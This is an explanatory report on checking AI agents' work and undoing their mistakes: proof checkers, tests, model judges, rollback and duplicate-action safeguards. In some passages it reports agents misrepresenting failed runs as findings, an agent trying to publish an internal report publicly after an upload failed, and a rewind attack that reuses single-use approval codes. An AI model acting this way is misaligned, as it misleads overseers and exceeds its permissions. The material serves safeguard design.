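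Preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a competition problem immediately with an answer key, and a program can use a good set of test cases to judge code that a person would find tedious to read. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players speeds up checking an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

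Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

An agent at work can usually wait a minute for a check's result and seldom needs it to rank answers, but the check must work on new cases. A developer can train a model on old refund requests that staff have already decided, while tomorrow's requests have no such decisions to check against. A task that is easy to train on can therefore still be hard to check in use, when a customer's money is at stake.

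### Proof checkers

The strongest checkers are programs that test mathematical proofs. Lean, the proof assistant that most recent projects use, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms or from something it has already accepted. Writing a proof for Lean is laborious because it must include steps that mathematicians consider too obvious to mention, but checking the finished proof takes only computer time.

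Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

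An agent on this project could try to prove one theorem from others in the plan, then use Lean to check whether the proof was correct. A faulty proof wasted one attempt but didn't get into the rest of the project. Checking also took little time compared with writing the proofs, since a computer with 96 processor cores can verify the whole proof from scratch in just under six hours.

The agents needed a way to keep track of the project as well as a checker. Anthropic's first attempts also used Lean, but they failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform designed at Columbia University that maps all the theorems and how they depend on each other. Each agent could use the map to see what still needed a proof, which it could not learn from Lean's check of a single theorem.

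Lean also cannot verify a statement until someone proves it, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. Agents therefore reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, records several false statements that these reviews caught. On the ninth day, agents found that a statement was false, corrected it, and finished the whole branch that depended on it within three hours. On the last morning, one reviewer argued about a case instead of computing it, and so passed a false lemma. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to write a proof.

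The run also shows that checking each step is different from checking the result. Prove2Me tests each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it depends on are true. Two theorems that each assumed the other, for example, could both have passed. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, on the evening of 17 August, nobody had yet checked that the pieces fitted together. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 pieces the next morning, and a day later built them as a single project that would have failed if any part had depended on an unproved assumption. They then used an outside tool to confirm that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a second, independently written checker to recheck the whole proof.

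Even this check, though perfect for correctness, would be only a proxy if the owner wanted a proof that people could read and build on. The agents had no comparable check for readability. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. The proof would also fail most of the formatting and length rules of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

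A second, larger project dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. Because people directed the work, this project is weaker evidence than the Fermat run that agents can be left alone for weeks.

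The Lean formalization of the classification of finite simple groups is better evidence of how much a strong checker adds to a weaker one. The agents worked from published papers, and checking only for agreement with those papers would have missed any errors in them. Lean exposed many errors, mostly misprints, faulty tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom also counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a problem in a published argument for that theorem and uses a different argument to avoid it.

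### Program tests

Most software has no proof of correctness, so programmers run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expect. Reid and colleagues call software engineering something of an exception among the tasks given to agents, because errors surface quickly and programs can verify the outputs.

Tests can support long runs too. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Building Linux exercises much of a compiler at once, and anyone can repeat the test. Unlike a proof, it doesn't establish that the compiler would handle every other program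 correctly.

Code can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days and asks an agent to write the code that enforces this. The shop supplies two tests, which check that the code accepts a purchase made five days ago and refuses one made 90 days ago. The agent writes code that accepts anything bought in the current calendar month or the one before. This code passes both tests, but it also accepts a lamp bought on 1 July and returned on 31 August, 61 days later.

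Tests at 30 and 31 days would catch this mistake, but not a misunderstanding that the tests share with the code. If the policy counts days from delivery and the agent writes both the code and the tests to count from the order, the tests will all pass. Tests are safer when someone other than the agent writes them from the policy itself, and when the agent doesn't have permission to edit them.

Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose a set of tests passes only 2% of wrong repairs, and an agent that can't find the right repair submits 20 different wrong ones. If each repair's chance of passing is independent of the others, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A repair that passed on the twentieth attempt therefore deserves less trust than one that passed on the first, so the system's owner should check how many attempts came before a success.

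### Recomputation, database rules and dry runs

Ordinary code can check many of the records that make up most office work. The shop's code can recompute a refund from the price paid, the quantity returned and any voucher. Its database can reject a second refund for the same item, or refunds that total more than the original payment. These checks cost almost nothing to run and don't depend on how the agent reached its decision.

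Automatically recomputing a figure can confirm that it follows from a record, but not that the agent chose the right record. If the agent has attached a complaint about a lamp to an order for a kettle, the code will correctly compute the kettle's price and the database checks will pass.

If code can check the agent's amount by recalculating it exactly, the code can supply that amount itself, and the step may not need a model. A proof checker, by contrast, can verify a proof that it could never have found. A language model is therefore best used for steps whose results ordinary code can check but not produce. One example is finding the sister's order, because code can then confirm that the order contains a lamp and went to the address she gave.

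When a step changes something, a dry run can show the effect in advance. The software either carries out the action on a copy of the data or lists the changes without making them. An agent told to close duplicate customer accounts could first list the accounts it would close, and a rule could stop it if the list had 4,000 entries instead of the expected 40.

A dry run can miss problems when the copy differs from the live systems. If the copy dates from last night, it won't contain a refund that a clerk paid this morning, so a second refund by the agent will look legitimate. A payment provider's test mode may accept a card that the customer's bank would refuse. A dry run also can't predict how a customer will react to a letter, because the copy covers only the shop's systems.

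### Summaries and legal memos

Checking a summary against its source catches unsupported statements much more reliably than omissions. Suppose an agent summarises 40 emails from a customer and writes that she received a broken lamp, sent photographs and asked for her money back. A program or another model can find the passage that supports each statement. But the summary omits the 31st email, in which she agreed to take a replacement instead. Nothing in the summary points to that email, so a checker can notice the omission only by reading all 40 emails and judging which facts matter, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

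If the shop knows in advance what a summary must cover, it can narrow the gap by requiring answers to fixed questions, such as what the customer last agreed to and on what date, and checking each answer against the most recent emails. This works for complaints, which tend to raise the same questions, but less well for summaries of unfamiliar research, where the most important point may be one nobody thought to ask about.

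Some parts of a legal memo are much easier to check than others. A program can check whether each cited case exists and whether each quotation matches the judgment. Deciding whether a case supports the argument requires someone who can read it as a lawyer would. Finding out whether the memo has missed the decisive case is harder still, because the reviewer may have to repeat the research. Reid and colleagues name law as a field where agents struggle because verification requires a qualified practitioner.

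Whether such an agent saves time depends on how long the lawyer takes to check its work. Suppose a lawyer takes six hours to write a memo, and must rewrite 30% of the agent's memos from scratch. If checking takes two hours, the average memo takes 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8 hours of the lawyer's time, a saving of more than a third. If a proper check takes five hours, the average rises to 6.8 hours, which is longer than writing the memo without the agent. Checking only the citations is quick, but the errors that remain will be mostly in the reasoning.

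### Models as checkers

When no rule can judge a piece of work, developers often ask another language model to judge it. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. A judge model can compare independent answers, two models can debate before a judge decides, or the software can take a vote among several answers from one model. The simplest is self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, or a stronger model supplies the criticism.

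These checks can fail the condition on cost by a wide margin. Ro and colleagues found that a single check on one output could take up to 28.9 times as long as producing the output and cost up to 53.2 times as much. More expensive checks weren't reliably more accurate, and some checks made the results worse by replacing right answers or introducing contradictions. The best-value check varied even between tasks of the same general type.

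Model reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, particularly if they come from the same developer or learned from similar text. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses were independent, only 4% of errors would get past both. If instead half of each reviewer's misses were errors that neither could detect, 11% would get past both. A second reviewer is likely to catch more errors by checking different evidence, such as the courier's records, than by rereading the same text. Classifiers that screen an agent's actions for danger have the same weakness when they are language models.

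#### Whether a model can correct itself

The weakest way to check a step is to ask the model that produced it. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the models of the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help, and often changed right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier successes at self-correction had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, but that answer isn't available in real use.

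That result describes old models, and newer ones notice some of their own mistakes. The Fermat records contain many examples. On the eighth day, an agent recalled a number as 1, saw that a formula gave a value that didn't fit, and worked out that the number was 2. On the eleventh day, an agent noticed that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation and redid the calculation.

Self-correction is still unreliable, however. Less than three hours after that repair, an agent withdrew its approval of a lemma because it had made the same kind of cancellation error. It found the mistake only after another agent objected. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they can't be used to estimate how often models catch their own errors.

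In the example from the eighth day, the agent could compare a formula with its memory. An agent that runs its code or looks up the order has similar evidence. Asking a model whether it is satisfied with a letter adds no evidence.

### Where to put the checks

Since model-based checks are expensive, Ro and colleagues tried to find out which steps most need them. Their system, Sherlock, works on workflows in which a model makes a new plan for each task, setting out all the steps and their connections before the work starts. To measure how much each step matters, they changed its instructions, removed some of its input, or replaced its output with a wrong one, then ran the rest of the workflow and recorded how much the final accuracy fell. They did this on more than 100 workflows and collected over 15,000 records.

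Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps often did less harm because later steps corrected them. Steps that combined several earlier results were more vulnerable than steps with a single input. Sherlock therefore starts by checking the last step, then the first, then the middle steps from most inputs to fewest, until the budget runs out. A small trained model chooses the kind of check for each step.

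Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no checking, across three sets of tasks in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a competing method that searches for good workflows by trial and error. Sherlock also saves time by starting the next steps while a check is still running, and discarding them if the check changes the result substantially. This cut the average wait for a fully checked answer by 48.7% on coding, 30.6% on mathematics and 21.9% on reasoning. Starting steps early is safe only when they have no effect outside the system, so a shop couldn't safely use this method to pay a refund while still checking the order.

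The main model in these experiments had only eight billion parameters, which is small even for 2025, and stronger models may fail at different steps. The finding about the last step is also partly true by definition, because replacing the last output with a wrong one makes the final answer wrong. More importantly, the experiments measure how much damage an error does at each step, not how often errors occur there. A step that almost never fails doesn't need an elaborate check, even if a failure there would ruin the whole task.

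For its own refund agent, the shop can combine the two. Let *e* be the chance of an error at a step, *d* the share of such errors that the check catches, *v* the amount by which an error there raises the chance that the whole case fails, *L* the loss from a failed case and *k* the cost of the check. If the system can repair every error it catches and false alarms cost little, the check pays for itself when

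*e* × *d* × *v* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose the agent matches a complaint to the wrong product 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of these errors, and 90% of the uncaught ones cause the case to fail. If each failed case loses $15, the check saves an average of 54 cents per case. Awkward sentences in the letter may be just as common, but if a check catches only half of them and only 10% of the uncaught ones cause a failure, it saves less than four cents per case. A model-based check that costs five cents is therefore worth running on the product match but not on the wording.

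Checks are harder to place with an agent than with a fixed workflow, because nobody knows the sequence of steps in advance. But the shop can attach checks to types of action instead of positions in the sequence. Every run has to select a customer's order before it can do anything useful, and every successful refund ends with a call to the payment tool, so the software can require a check at both points regardless of what the agent does in between.

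### Work without a checker

The record in mathematics is a poor guide to work that can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

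In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on an earlier round of the same project, which used slightly older models. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The paper warns that this does not mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier criteria, and staff would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a colleague had submitted it. A person would still have to find and repair each mistake.

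An error can pass unnoticed when there is no checker. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Each run had completed as instructed, and the software did not flag the low limit as an error.

A simple rule could have caught this failure by stopping the analysis if more than, say, 5% of runs returned nothing, until the cause was found. But people usually think of such a rule only after seeing the failure, and the next experiment may go wrong in a way the rule doesn't cover. No comparable rule exists for another of the failures, a chart that Claude Fable 5.1 crammed with too much information to communicate anything clearly, even though the model had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to work from.

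Epoch's tasks differ from the proofs in more than whether the work can be checked automatically, so checking may not fully explain the contrast in results. Epoch's tasks also require background knowledge of the organisation and a sense of what its readers want, and developers have trained models far more intensively on mathematics. Within Epoch's tasks, however, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. They had also dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. People can still delegate work that can't be checked automatically if it is simple enough for a person to judge at a glance.

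### Checking the letter

The shop can divide the refund letter in the same way as the legal memo. Code can confirm that the letter gives the customer's name, the right order and the amount the payment system recorded. It can also reject a letter that mentions a voucher when the shop hasn't issued one. These checks cover the mistakes most likely to lead to a dispute.

To check tone, the shop could ask a model to flag letters that sound cold or defensive. To test the flags, staff would need to rate perhaps 200 letters without seeing the model's results, so that the shop could compare the two. Agreement with staff would still measure only indirectly how customers feel, and few customers write back to say that a letter was kind.

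A cheaper solution is to change the step so that less of it needs checking. Staff can write a dozen letters for the common outcomes, leaving spaces for the product, the amount and the date. The agent then chooses a letter and fills in the spaces, and code checks both against the order. Staff judge the tone only once, when they write the letters. If none of the letters fits a complaint, the agent can pass it to a person to write the reply.

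## Whether an agent can back out of a mistake and carry on

The fourth premise, that somebody can correct the error, has two parts. If a check reveals that an agent handling a disputed delivery has been asking about the wrong parcel, the agent has to resume the task correctly without losing too much work, and somebody has to repair any harm already done, such as an email sent to the wrong customer. The agent can often resume the task even when the harm can't be repaired.

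### What the agent believes and what it has changed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two layers. The belief state, which the paper calls epistemic, is the agent's context, and software can always restore an earlier version by cutting off the end of the history. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside its context, such as files, bookings, payments and messages. Software can undo only some of these changes.

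Problems arise when a recovery restores one layer and leaves the other. If the agent has put a note on the wrong customer's account and the recovery corrects only its beliefs, the note stays and a clerk may act on it. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) warns that revising decisions in the context alone can leave an agent trapped, because its earlier changes to the environment remain. The agent can also lose track of a change it made. If it emails a customer at step 10 and the software then cuts its history back to step 7, nothing in its context shows that it sent the email.

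*AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that records an agent's history alongside changes in its environment, so that it can restore both together. To rewind, the agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as an explanation it has ruled out. The software restores the environment and the context to that checkpoint, then adds the note. This works for an environment that the software controls, which for the shop might include a draft letter but not the customer's inbox.

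### Four responses to a failure

An agent, or the software around it, can respond to a failure in four ways.

| Response | What it keeps | What it loses | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the step again | The history and all completed work | The effort of one step | A temporary fault, such as a timeout |
| Continue with the error in view | All completed work and the evidence of the mistake | A clean history | A mistake the agent can correct directly |
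| Return to a checkpoint | Work done before the checkpoint | Later work, and its lessons unless the software saves them | A mistake that later steps relied on |
| Start afresh | The original task | All the work so far | A mistake whose origin nobody can find |

If an agent retries or continues after a mistake, any wrong claims stay in its history. It can remove them by returning to a point before the mistake, but the longer the error goes unnoticed, the more work it has to discard.

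Suppose the agent chooses the wrong parcel at step 8. If a check reveals this after step 12, returning to the checkpoint before step 8 discards five steps, while starting again discards all 12. If nobody notices until after step 50, returning to the checkpoint discards 43 steps and starting again discards 50. The checkpoint saves seven steps in both cases, but seven is a small part of 50.

The later a mistake is found, the more likely it is to have also had effects outside the shop. If each step has a 5% chance of sending something out, there is an 81% chance that nothing has gone out four steps after the mistake, but only a 12% chance after 42 steps. A shop can limit the harm from late discovery by having the agent research and draft first, and send nothing until a check has confirmed the parcel.

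Zhai and colleagues compared several of these responses in simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and preparing and publishing a report. Partway through, a simulated user changed the request so that it conflicted with something the agent had already done. A model scored the results from 1 to 5. In the table, "rollback" means returning to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that the agent couldn't simply reverse.

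| Response to the change | Quality | Completed actions discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Continue with the new request in view | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo what can be undone and start afresh | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |

Rollback and starting afresh produced results of similar quality. Rollback preserved far more completed work but used about 17% more tokens, so its advantage is that it avoids repeating actions that are slow, costly or annoying to other people. Continuing without rolling back did as well as rollback when the user only added a requirement (3.63 against 3.60), but much worse when the user imposed a new restriction (1.92 against 2.72), because the earlier actions now broke the rules.

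The agents in this experiment were told explicitly what had changed. An agent that has misread a courier's record is not told about its mistake, so it also has to work out where it went wrong.

### Going back without forgetting why

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built RIR, a recovery system for agents that have to find their own mistakes. RIR has to decide when to go back, how far, and what to remember.

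A reviewing model examines the run whenever the agent asks for help and every four to eight steps, with shorter intervals when the run looks doubtful. If it decides to go back, a model identifies the stretch where the trouble probably began, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch before the obstacle appeared, to keep as much good work as possible.

Before restoring the checkpoint, the system extracts lessons from the steps it is about to discard. It keeps general facts about the environment, routes that worked, and an explanation of the failure, but leaves out claims about the current state. The shop's agent would keep "the courier's search needs a postcode", which would still be true after a rollback, but not "the draft letter names the right parcel", because the rollback may have removed that draft.

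Yu and colleagues tested RIR on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and GAIA's web and file tasks. They compared it with five other methods, giving each the same model and interaction limit. The table shows average success across the three sets for RIR and three of these methods. Reflexion has the agent write down lessons from failure, and GA-Rollback restores earlier states.

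| Model | Plain ReAct agent | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% | 40.99% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 58.06% | 47.72% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% | 69.97% | 76.54% |

RIR beat the best alternative by 3.09, 6.57 and 3.04 percentage points. It lost one of the nine comparisons, on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion led by about three tasks. Yu and colleagues partly blame the 24-step limit, which left few steps to try something else after going back.

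Rollback alone does not explain the gains. With two of the three models, GA-Rollback did worse than an agent with no recovery system. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, and RIR about once. Rolling back too readily may therefore be part of the problem, because it discards exploration that would have been useful.

A further test on ScienceWorld, using DeepSeek-V3, measured the effects of RIR's two parts, keeping the lessons and restoring the environment, separately and together. The plain agent succeeded on 67.89% of tasks. Keeping the lessons alone gave 70.48%, and restoring the environment alone gave 69.37%. Doing both gave 76.75%, a gain of nearly nine points, although the two separate gains add up to only about four. When the scheduled reviews came at fixed intervals, success fell to 69.00%, even though the system reviewed the run and went back more often.

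RIR added considerable work, about ten extra model calls per ScienceWorld task. These environments are also easy to restore. A simulated kitchen returns exactly to its earlier state, and on GAIA the software restored the agent's own files. The results show that going back helps when the software can reset the environment, but not how well it works when the agent has already written to a customer.

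### Undoing failed repairs

Cloud computing is a harder test because the agent works on a live system that is already faulty. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. If the repair fails, the software undoes it and the agents try another.

Each attempt works as follows:

1. The software records the state of the system and blocks other agents in STRATUS from changing it.
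2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. The software stores each change, with the state before it, on a stack.
3. The software compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.
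5. If the fault remains, the repair agent plans another attempt, up to a limit of nine retries.

Severity can rise during an attempt as long as it is no higher at the end. Moving work off a faulty machine, for instance, might raise it from 12 to 18 before bringing it down to 9. If a bad software patch raises severity from 15 to 30, the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers still get worse service during the attempt, which is one reason for the limit on commands.

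The design depends on every change being reversible, so STRATUS refuses commands it cannot undo. It also replaces some destructive commands with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, and then removed parts of STRATUS.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
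|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undoing cost the most and solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each repair attempt started from the damage left by the last. Under the break-even rule, undoing and retrying is worth its extra model cost over a single attempt if an unsolved fault costs more than about $1.33. The added 12 minutes may matter more during an outage.

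Thirteen problems is a small test, and the score on a second benchmark, ITBench, is weaker evidence than it appears. STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems there, but in eight problems it took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected component. A real configuration error would usually survive a restart. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that changes involving an outside system or an application's own data are hard to undo perfectly.

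Other repair agents already work on live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists several whose operators report faster diagnosis, but cautions that every such report comes from the company that built the agent. One operator found that its agent introduced errors in 7.1% of cases after more than a year of use, so even a useful repair agent needs a way to back out of its mistakes.

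### How much research covers rollback

Few studies of long-lived agents deal with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 exposed a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, at least one of the two classifiers applied the rollback label to 19, but both applied it to only 11. The total also combines three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest. Their count covers research up to June 2026, so it doesn't measure how many commercial products have an undo button, but it suggests that builders have little published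 evidence to guide them.

### Prepared handlers and improvised substitutes

A workflow can recover from mistakes more easily than an agent because its programmer knows where it can fail. When the refund workflow looks up an order, the lookup can time out, return nothing or return two orders. The programmer can write a response to each of these faults, called a handler, and test it by triggering the fault.

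*AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. Despite its name, the system is a workflow that analyses a research idea, writes search queries and scores papers. It saves the result of each stage and marks the stage as not started, in progress, completed or failed. If a model provider is temporarily overloaded, the system retries, waiting longer each time. If the user's credit has run out, it stops, and the user can resume later from the saved results. It also looks for jobs that are marked as in progress but that no program is working on.

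In a prototype, 99.2% of jobs at the model stage finished. Samanta and colleagues didn't run the same workload without the recovery features, so we can't tell how many jobs those features saved. The completion rate also doesn't measure the quality of the finished work.

An agent can deal with failures that nobody planned for. If the courier's database is down, the agent might look up the parcel on the courier's public tracking page instead, which doesn't change any data. A workflow without a handler for that fault would have to stop and pass the case to staff.

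The same flexibility is dangerous when the substitute achieves the stated goal but breaks an unstated condition. Anthropic reports a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier that screens the agent's actions blocked the attempt, and the software prompted the user to decide what to do next.

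Colleagues could have read the report at either destination, but only the internal drive would have kept it from everyone else. The person who asked for the upload probably saw no need to mention this restriction, because the choice of drive already implied it. The agent's fallback would still have shared the report, but without the restriction. If the publication had gone through, the agent would have seen only a success message.

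*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) lists fallback modes that quietly relax a policy among the failures that can occur while a service still looks healthy. A reviewer can read any such fallbacks in a workflow before release, but an agent may invent one during a run.

A shop can let an agent improvise more when reading than when writing. If a search fails, the agent may try any other source it already has permission to read. If a payment, upload or message fails, it may retry through the same channel or use an alternative that staff have listed. Otherwise, it must ask. The tool's error message can include this rule, since that is when the agent is most likely to need it, but code should also enforce it. The agent will sometimes have to ask before using a harmless alternative, such as a second internal drive that nobody thought to list.

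### Payments and emails that happen twice

Returning to a checkpoint can create a new error when the agent has already acted on the outside world. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, illustrate this with a transfer of $500 to a man called Bob:

1. The software saves a checkpoint. The agent then writes a transfer request with a new random reference number, and the bank pays.
2. The agent asks a receipt service to confirm the payment. Bob controls this service, and its faulty reply crashes the agent.
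3. The software restores the checkpoint, which dates from before the transfer.
4. The agent has no record of the payment, so it writes the request again, with a different reference number.
5. The bank finds no earlier request with that number and pays another $500.

Banks and other services normally prevent duplicates by having the caller attach a unique key to each request. If the same key arrives twice, the service doesn't carry out the request again. This works for ordinary programs because they can resend exactly the same request. A language model writes the request again when it retries, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even at settings meant to make its output repeatable.

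Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model against a simulated bank. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. Zheng's team set up the runs to trigger the fault, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in normal use. But users have reported related problems in all 12 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed, including emails sent again in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

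A restart can also let an agent reuse an approval. Suppose a manager issues a single-use code that lets the agent delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it received the code, then tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both trials when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used codes.

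The first remedy is to have ordinary code create the request key, and to store it where a rollback can't erase it. The shop could build the key from the order number, the item and the return number, so any second attempt to refund the same lamp produces the same key. The return number matters because a customer who bought two identical lamps may return them separately, and the second refund would be legitimate.

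The second remedy is a log of the effects already produced, also kept outside the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a system that records every irreversible tool call and compares new calls with the log after a restart. If a new call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the saved response without repeating the action. If the recipient or the amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. It also warns an agent that tries to reuse a spent approval code.

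ACRFence relies on a language model to decide whether two calls mean the same thing, and the model could be wrong or an attacker could fool it. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built the system when they described it. But the general idea has wider support. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another recovery system, Crab, that supplies saved responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

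For refunds, the shop can avoid the difficult comparison because the order, item and return number identify each payment. Duplicate emails are harder to detect because the agent may word the second one differently and the mail service may not check for duplicates. The shop's own software can record that it is about to send a particular kind of email for a particular case, send it, and then record that it was sent.

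The software could still crash after sending the letter but before recording that it was sent. The log would then show an attempt with no result, and the software couldn't tell from the log alone whether the customer received anything. It should first check the mail service's records. If those don't show what happened, the shop can resend an acknowledgement, because a duplicate does little harm. If the software can't tell whether a payment went through, it should hold the case until the payment provider or a clerk confirms what happened.

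## Whether an action can be undone

After an agent returns to the right task, somebody still has to repair any damage it has done, either by restoring the earlier state or by making up for the change.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. The earlier state is on record in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
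3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the shop's agent cancels the wrong order. If the order system keeps cancelled orders and lets the agent reopen them, the agent can undo the mistake as long as the item is still in stock. If only a manager can reopen an order, the agent can't undo the mistake itself, even though the record still exists. If another customer has since bought the last lamp, reopening the order won't get the lamp back.

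### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each class. The examples below are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Searching the shop's orders | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three requirements met | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
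| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Revoking a colleague's access | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No action would be enough | Sending a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

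If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The class can also depend on the call's details, since the same file tool may either preview an edit or make it. An unclassified tool normally counts as R4. The classes describe calls that work as requested, so they don't cover faults in the tools.

The difference between R1 and R2 can be very small. In one test, the researchers created a database table that numbers its own rows, then deleted it, which left behind an empty internal table. Most owners would accept that, but the database is no longer exactly as it was, so creating a table counts as R2.

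### Reversibility, severity and permission

How serious a mistake is depends on more than whether it can be undone. Nobody can unsend an email that says "we have received your message", but it rarely does any harm. If the agent wrongly closes a business customer's account, a clerk can reopen it with one click, but a customer who loses $200 a day while the account is closed will have lost $600 if nobody notices for three days. The total harm from a mistake is the harm done before anyone notices, plus the cost of the repair, plus whatever the repair can't put right.

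Whether an action can be undone is separate from whether it is permitted. A clerk may be allowed to send a letter that nobody can recall, and an agent may be able to restore a file perfectly even though it had no right to touch it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present their classes as a supplement to limits on permission and severity. A shop that relied on the classes alone would need a person to approve every acknowledgement email, because a sent email cannot be reliably recalled.

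### How reliable the labels are

The researchers labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0 (read-only), 31 R1 (exactly restorable), 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 57% are irreversible by these labels and only 15% are exactly restorable. These figures cover which tools are available, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with help from AI.

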